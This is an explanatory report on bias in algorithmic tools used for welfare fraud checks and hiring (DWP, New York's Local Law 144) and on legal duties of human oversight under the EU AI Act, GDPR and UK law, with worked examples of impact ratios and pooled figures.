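DWP does not treat the sample as a measure of fraud across all requests. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs, DWP's most senior official said the department had no formal programme of random enquiries for this purpose. DWP infers the level of fraud from its wider fraud statistics, which put fraud and error in advances at between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25.

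### The groups DWP left out

British equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability, but DWP tested only one of them, age. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about the others, and too few of those the model flagged had answered. DWP uses such answers only if at least 70% of people give them, because those who answer may differ from those who don't. It says it could find no direct proxies for the other characteristics. It also tested nationality, couples and reported illness, but warned that these are not proxies for race, marriage or disability.

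The 70% rule is a reasonable protection against misleading figures. Its effect, though, is that DWP has no published result for race or sex, and cannot tell whether a disparity falls mainly on, say, older women. Grouped figures from a national statistics office, like those that revealed the disparities at the Dutch agency DUO, might fill part of the gap. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

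An earlier and broader internal analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that internal documents also reveal disparities in several of DWP's pilot models.

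In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) states that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) showed the authority's staff classified information that assured them the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. The authority concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage from the model.

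The first finding does not establish the second, because a model can disadvantage a group without using data about it, as DUO's profile did. DWP's model flagged non-UK nationals at more than twice the rate of UK nationals, whatever information it used. EU citizens may have fared better than other non-UK nationals, but the published figures do not separate the two groups.

### What the auditors and MPs found

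The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, pressed DWP to release its fairness results. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* quotes the committee's conclusion that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that the committee was willing to see the results in confidence. DWP then published the July 2025 analysis, its first detailed public account.

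The National Audit Office, which audits government departments, drew a plainer conclusion from DWP's figures than the department had. In *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, it reports that the model over-referred people aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals, who were therefore more likely to have to find extra evidence. A correct final decision doesn't undo that harm. The auditors relied on DWP's analysis, so they did not measure the bias independently.

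They estimated that the model had saved £4.4 million since May 2022. Schofield put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. That is roughly 2,300 refusals a year, which Trendall compares with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that such small gains raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. DWP argues that its controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud, but that doesn't show how much the model contributed.

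MPs also found it hard to learn which other systems government bodies were using. By February 2026 the government's transparency website had 125 records of algorithms, only 11 of which mentioned fraud, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud 'underdeveloped', say MPs*. Even a published record may not reveal much. DWP withheld 17 fields from its entry on the advances model, saying the details could help fraudsters.

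### A model for choosing which claims to review

DWP may soon use AI in a much larger programme, Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. About 6,000 people were doing this work by March 2025 and had reviewed 1.15 million claims, according to Civil Service World's *Fraud and error*. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a model to help choose claims for review. DWP again said that staff would make all the decisions.

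A month earlier, the MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. DWP replied that it did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The statement may be accurate, because the advances model sends requests to staff for a payment decision, and a case review is not necessarily a fraud investigation. But the answer did not give MPs the figures they would need to judge either model.

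Staff decide too late to prevent some of the harm in these reviews. If a model selects honest claimants from one group for review more often than those from other groups, that group will spend more time answering questions and finding documents, even if staff clear every one of them. DWP could measure this during the test by comparing the model's selections with a random sample.

### British audits of recruitment tools

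In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office published the results of its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools, with almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names instead of asking them.

The first problem reverses the usual worry about human oversight, because the tool made it easier for a recruiter to discriminate. The second weakens any test for bias. If a supplier misclassifies many Black applicants as White, its figures will understate the difference between the two groups.

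Auditing suppliers is an efficient way to find such faults because one product may serve many employers. But it can reveal little about whether a recruiter at a given employer reads the rejected applications or just accepts the ranking. To find that out, a regulator would have to examine employers' decisions as well as the software.

### What New York's law makes employers calculate

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* prohibits employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

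The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool recommends 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75, which is below the 80% threshold that PwC applied to DUO. But New York's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

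Auditors must also report results for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, which can reveal bias that the separate figures miss. For example, if each group has 100 applicants and a tool selects 50 White men, 50 Black women, 30 White women and 30 Black men, then men and women have the same selection rate, 40%, and so do Black and White applicants. But the impact ratio for White women and Black men is 0.6.

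Some tools produce a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This comparison can mislead if the employer interviews only the top candidates. With 100 applicants in each of two groups, 50 from each might score above the median, giving a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews the top 20, and 16 are from one group and 4 from the other, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.25.

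The audits required by the law cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not detect bias against older or disabled applicants. The law also does not require employers to compare the tool's recommendations with recruiters' decisions. An audit could therefore find a tool fair even if recruiters follow its recommendations only for the group they prefer.

### How human discretion takes a tool outside the law

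The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

An employer that bases its decision 40% on an AI score, 30% on a CV review and 30% on an interview therefore needs an audit. It no longer needs one if it lowers the score's weight to 30%, raises the interview's to 40% and never lets the score overrule the other evidence, even though the tool and its bias stay the same.

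Few recruiters work with explicit percentages, so employers have to judge how much a score matters. In both the Washington CV study and the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people's own accounts were a poor guide to how much the AI had influenced them, so an employer could honestly but wrongly believe that its recruiters use a score as a minor factor. Comparing recruiters' decisions with and without the score would be better evidence than asking them.

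The rule also gives employers an incentive to describe their recruiters as independent, to avoid the cost of an audit and the embarrassment of a bad result. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The others did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and some may have decided that their recruiters had enough discretion for the rule not to apply.

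Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have produced results this even, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. Published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

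New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and identified one possible breach. The State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible breaches, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

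These were possible breaches of the audit law, not findings of discrimination against applicants, and some companies may account for several of them. Still, the difference suggests that employers had little reason to fear getting caught. Fines can reach $1,500 a day, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, but they are a weak deterrent if the city misses most breaches.

### What pooled figures hide

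Even a properly conducted audit can miss serious bias if it combines results from different jobs. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) describes a 2026 Stanford University study of 4 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,700 positions, all screened with one supplier's tool. The researchers applied the 80% rule to each position separately and found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the tool disadvantaged their group.

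Earlier research had averaged results across all of a supplier's positions. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained that a tool might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disadvantage it for finance jobs, so the average would look balanced. The invented figures below show how this could happen.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
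| Warehouse jobs | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Finance jobs | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio is perfect, although the tool fails the 80% rule for both jobs. Selecting Black applicants at a higher rate for warehouse work does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

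Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose a tool selects 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, whatever their race. If 80% of one group apply for warehouse jobs and 80% of the other apply for finance jobs, the pooled rates are 52% and 28%, and the impact ratio is 0.54. The same effect helps explain the racial gap among Kentucky's bail defendants, who lived in counties with different judges.

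The 26% figure does not mean that the tool wrongly rejected a quarter of Black applicants, because many of those who applied for the affected positions would have had the same result under a fair tool. The researchers estimate that about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward if the tool had advanced the disadvantaged groups at the same rate as the most favoured one. That is about 1% of all applications, though the loss fell entirely on the disadvantaged groups. The estimate assumes that equal rates would have been right for each position, which may not be true if the groups' qualifications differed.

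Auditing each position separately is harder for a single employer. If 20 people from each of two groups apply, and a fair tool gives everyone a 50% chance, the ratio will fall below 0.8 nearly half the time by chance. With 200 from each group, this will happen only 2 or 3% of the time. The Stanford researchers had an average of more than 2,300 applications per position, but most employers would have to combine similar jobs or several years of hiring to get a reliable answer.

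The study's figures cover which candidates the tool advanced, so they do not show whether recruiters later narrowed the gaps, as they did at Jobindex, or widened them.

Bana warned that the employer, not the supplier, is legally responsible, although a federal judge has ruled that the software company Workday can count as an employer because it screens applicants on its clients' behalf. US employment law also assesses hiring one position at a time. An employer that relies on a supplier's pooled audit could therefore be liable for discrimination that the audit was not designed to find.

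## Legal duties of human oversight

Laws in the European Union and Britain give organisations reasons to have a person review automated decisions, and regulators have described what makes such a review genuine. These rules deal mostly with what overseers know and whether they may override the tool, and contain almost nothing on caseloads, targets or what happens to staff who disagree with it. The most detailed duties, in the EU's AI Act, will not apply to hiring, lending or benefit systems until December 2027.

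### What the AI Act will require

The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, and parts of policing, migration control and justice.

Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

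- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

The duty concerning automation bias is modest, because awareness was only a partial defence in Skitka's flight-simulator experiment.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. A second check may help if the two people work independently, but in Skitka's experiment a second crew member made no detectable difference.

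The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logs would help an auditor measure adherence only if they recorded both the system's recommendation and the overseer's decision, which Article 26 does not require.

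"Necessary support" in Article 26 could include a manageable caseload, but the article does not define the term. It also preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources, so an employer could argue that it is free to set caseloads. The Commission has to write guidelines on the article, which could settle the question.

### When the duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same new dates as the regulation.

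| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, lending and benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

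The exemption for existing systems could be large. If a supplier launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, private employers using it would not have to comply with Article 26, and the supplier could keep selling the same model under the exemption. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid redesigning their tools afterwards, even if a redesign would reduce bias.

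Since February 2025, Article 4 has also required providers and deployers to attend to their staff's AI literacy. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, so they must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU has thus delayed the duty to give overseers authority and support while keeping a weaker duty to educate them, although trials have produced little evidence that general AI-literacy training improves oversight.

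The amendment's new Article 4a also makes it easier for deployers to look for bias, but does not oblige them to do so. It lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Dutch agency DUO, which did not record ethnicity, needed figures from Statistics Netherlands to reveal the disparity in its checks.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

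The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to many of these systems. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as being refused a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

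The word "solely" gives organisations an obvious defence, which is to point to an employee who approved the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice weakened this defence in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A person turned down by a lender had asked SCHUFA about the data behind their score. SCHUFA refused to reveal how it weighted the data, and argued that it only supplied the score while the lender made the decision.

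The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would leave a gap in people's protection. SCHUFA could avoid explaining the score because it had not made the lending decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The judgment makes overseers' behaviour legally important, but the court did not say how often they must follow a score for their reliance on it to count as strong. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Staff who carefully checked an accurate score could follow it about as often. A judge would therefore need to know how staff reached their decisions as well as how often they agreed with the score.

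Privacy regulators had already said that a token review does not count. In 2019, the ICO summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board as requiring reviewers to weigh up each recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and to have the authority and competence to go against it.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules, in force since 5 February 2026. Under Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Data protection and privacy*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may now make most types of significant decision this way if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The ICO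 describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

The Act does not define "meaningful", though it lets ministers specify which cases count. Its test for the intelligence services is much weaker, because a decision falls outside the rules if the process gives someone an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if they do not use that opportunity.

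The ICO has proposed a fuller test in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
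- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision, not just in occasional spot checks. The organisation should also record how the person was involved.

Many employers may fail this test without realising it. The ICO found in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, that most employers thought their tools only supported managers' decisions, but the evidence suggested that these employers were making solely automated ones. Managers with many applications concentrated on high scorers and were unlikely to read low scorers' answers.

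In the report's example, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager reads about the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, so the ICO treats the rejections as solely automated. The manager had already been trained to review every score, so more of the same training would probably not help.

Time may be the real obstacle. Suppose 300 people apply and the tool marks 60 applications green. At three minutes each, reading the green applications takes three hours and reading all of them takes 15. Under the ICO's position, the employer must either spend the other 12 hours reading the rest or accept that it is rejecting people automatically and give them the legal safeguards.

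The guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

### Knowledge and working conditions

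The table separates duties concerning what overseers know from those concerning the conditions they work in.

| Rule | Knowledge | Power to change the decision | Time, targets and protection for dissent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Support for AI literacy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understanding the system and its output, awareness of automation bias | Ability to override or stop the system | Not mentioned | From December 2027 for Annex III uses |
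| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence and training | Authority | "Necessary support", undefined | From December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not mentioned | Human intervention after some automated decisions | Not mentioned | In force |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Not mentioned | Meaningful involvement, or intervention on request | Not mentioned | In force |
| ICO's five criteria | Training and qualifications | Discretion and authority | Not mentioned | Draft |

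Formal authority to override a tool may mean little if using it brings penalties or extra work. An employer covered by Article 26 could train its staff well and tell them they may override the tool, but also require them to stay within 1% of its predictions, the target naviHealth reportedly gave its case managers. A regulator could argue that staff who risk dismissal for missing the target lack real authority. The employer could reply that the article does not mention targets. It could reply similarly if it required a written explanation only from staff who rejected a recommendation.

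In 2019 the ICO advised that reviewers should be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The five criteria in the 2026 draft do not mention this.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's advice

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, addresses overseers' working conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). It recommends stable contracts, fair wages, healthy working hours and enough time for each review. It also argues that overseers can act independently only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system.

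This advice has no legal force. The EDPS states that the paper does not aim to offer any legal interpretation, so an overseer with too little time could not enforce its recommendations. Regulators could still draw on the paper when deciding what "necessary support" means.

The EDPS uses real cases to show how employers can undermine oversight. In Poland, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to jobseekers' profiles because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but they worked under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed notices without proper review. These cases make it plausible that targets do harm, but they do not show how many mistakes staff would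 have caught without the targets.

Some of the EDPS paper's other evidence is weaker than it appears. The paper cites the Joint Research Centre's study for the finding that employees put their company's interests ahead of fairness, but that finding came from the study's interviews, not its experiment.

The paper also proposes that an organisation should presume the system is making the decisions when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This presumption resembles the SCHUFA ruling but would apply to any organisation that uses a recommendation system, not just those that supply scores to others.

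### Green's case against oversight rules

Better working conditions might not be enough to make human oversight work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed tool seem acceptable. An agency can then adopt the tool without fixing it and blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

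This argument fits DWP's untested reliance on human review of its fraud-risk model and New York City's hiring law, which exempts a tool from audits if recruiters keep enough discretion. But neither example shows that oversight rules led anyone to adopt a flawed tool. To show that, researchers would need to know which tools organisations would have abandoned if they could not have promised a human check.

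Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for a given decision and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Article 14 of the AI Act is less demanding because it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but sets no test of whether they do.

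A welfare agency could produce such evidence by testing the tool and its overseers on closed claims whose true outcome it knows. Suppose it used the tool from the earlier welfare example, which wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in one group and 20% in the other. Overseers would review the flags under their usual deadlines and approval rules. If the error rates after review were still close to 10% and 20%, the agency could not present the review as protection against the bias. It would have to change the tool or the overseers' working conditions, or abandon the plan. It would also need to repeat the test later, because people may check more carefully during a trial and caseloads can grow.

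The proposal has drawbacks. Employers rarely know how rejected applicants would have performed, so a test of hiring decisions would often have no correct answers to check them against. Waiting for proof could also keep a worse human process in place. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the tool when they overrode it. An agency should therefore compare the tool and its overseers with existing practice as well as with the tool alone.

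### Reasons to keep a person involved

Another reply to Green is that a person may be involved for reasons other than catching errors, such as to justify a decision, to respect the dignity of the people it affects or to bear liability for it. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price made this point in a 2023 article, *Humans in the Loop*.

One benefit of human oversight is discretion. General rules cannot anticipate every case, and a person can respond to facts or values that the tool ignores. Virginia's judges used this discretion when they spared some young offenders jail. An agency that relied on an accuracy test alone could remove a form of mercy that the public wanted to keep.

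Human review also lets people contest decisions. Someone who has lost a benefit may have new evidence, and needs an official who can consider it and change the outcome. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this "intervention" after an automated decision from "involvement" while the decision is being made. But intervention helps only those who ask for it, and a job applicant may not know that a tool treated their group unfairly.

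A human decision-maker can take responsibility for a decision and give reasons for it, but the organisation may use that person as a scapegoat. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Holding overseers responsible is fair only if they had the time and power to decide differently.

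These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they do not show that the person will correct a biased tool. An agency could employ officials to hear objections and make exceptions, but would still have to prove separately that its tool treats groups fairly. Even for this role, the officials would need reasonable working conditions. Polish counsellors, for example, would have had little time in their short interviews to consider a jobseeker's objection.
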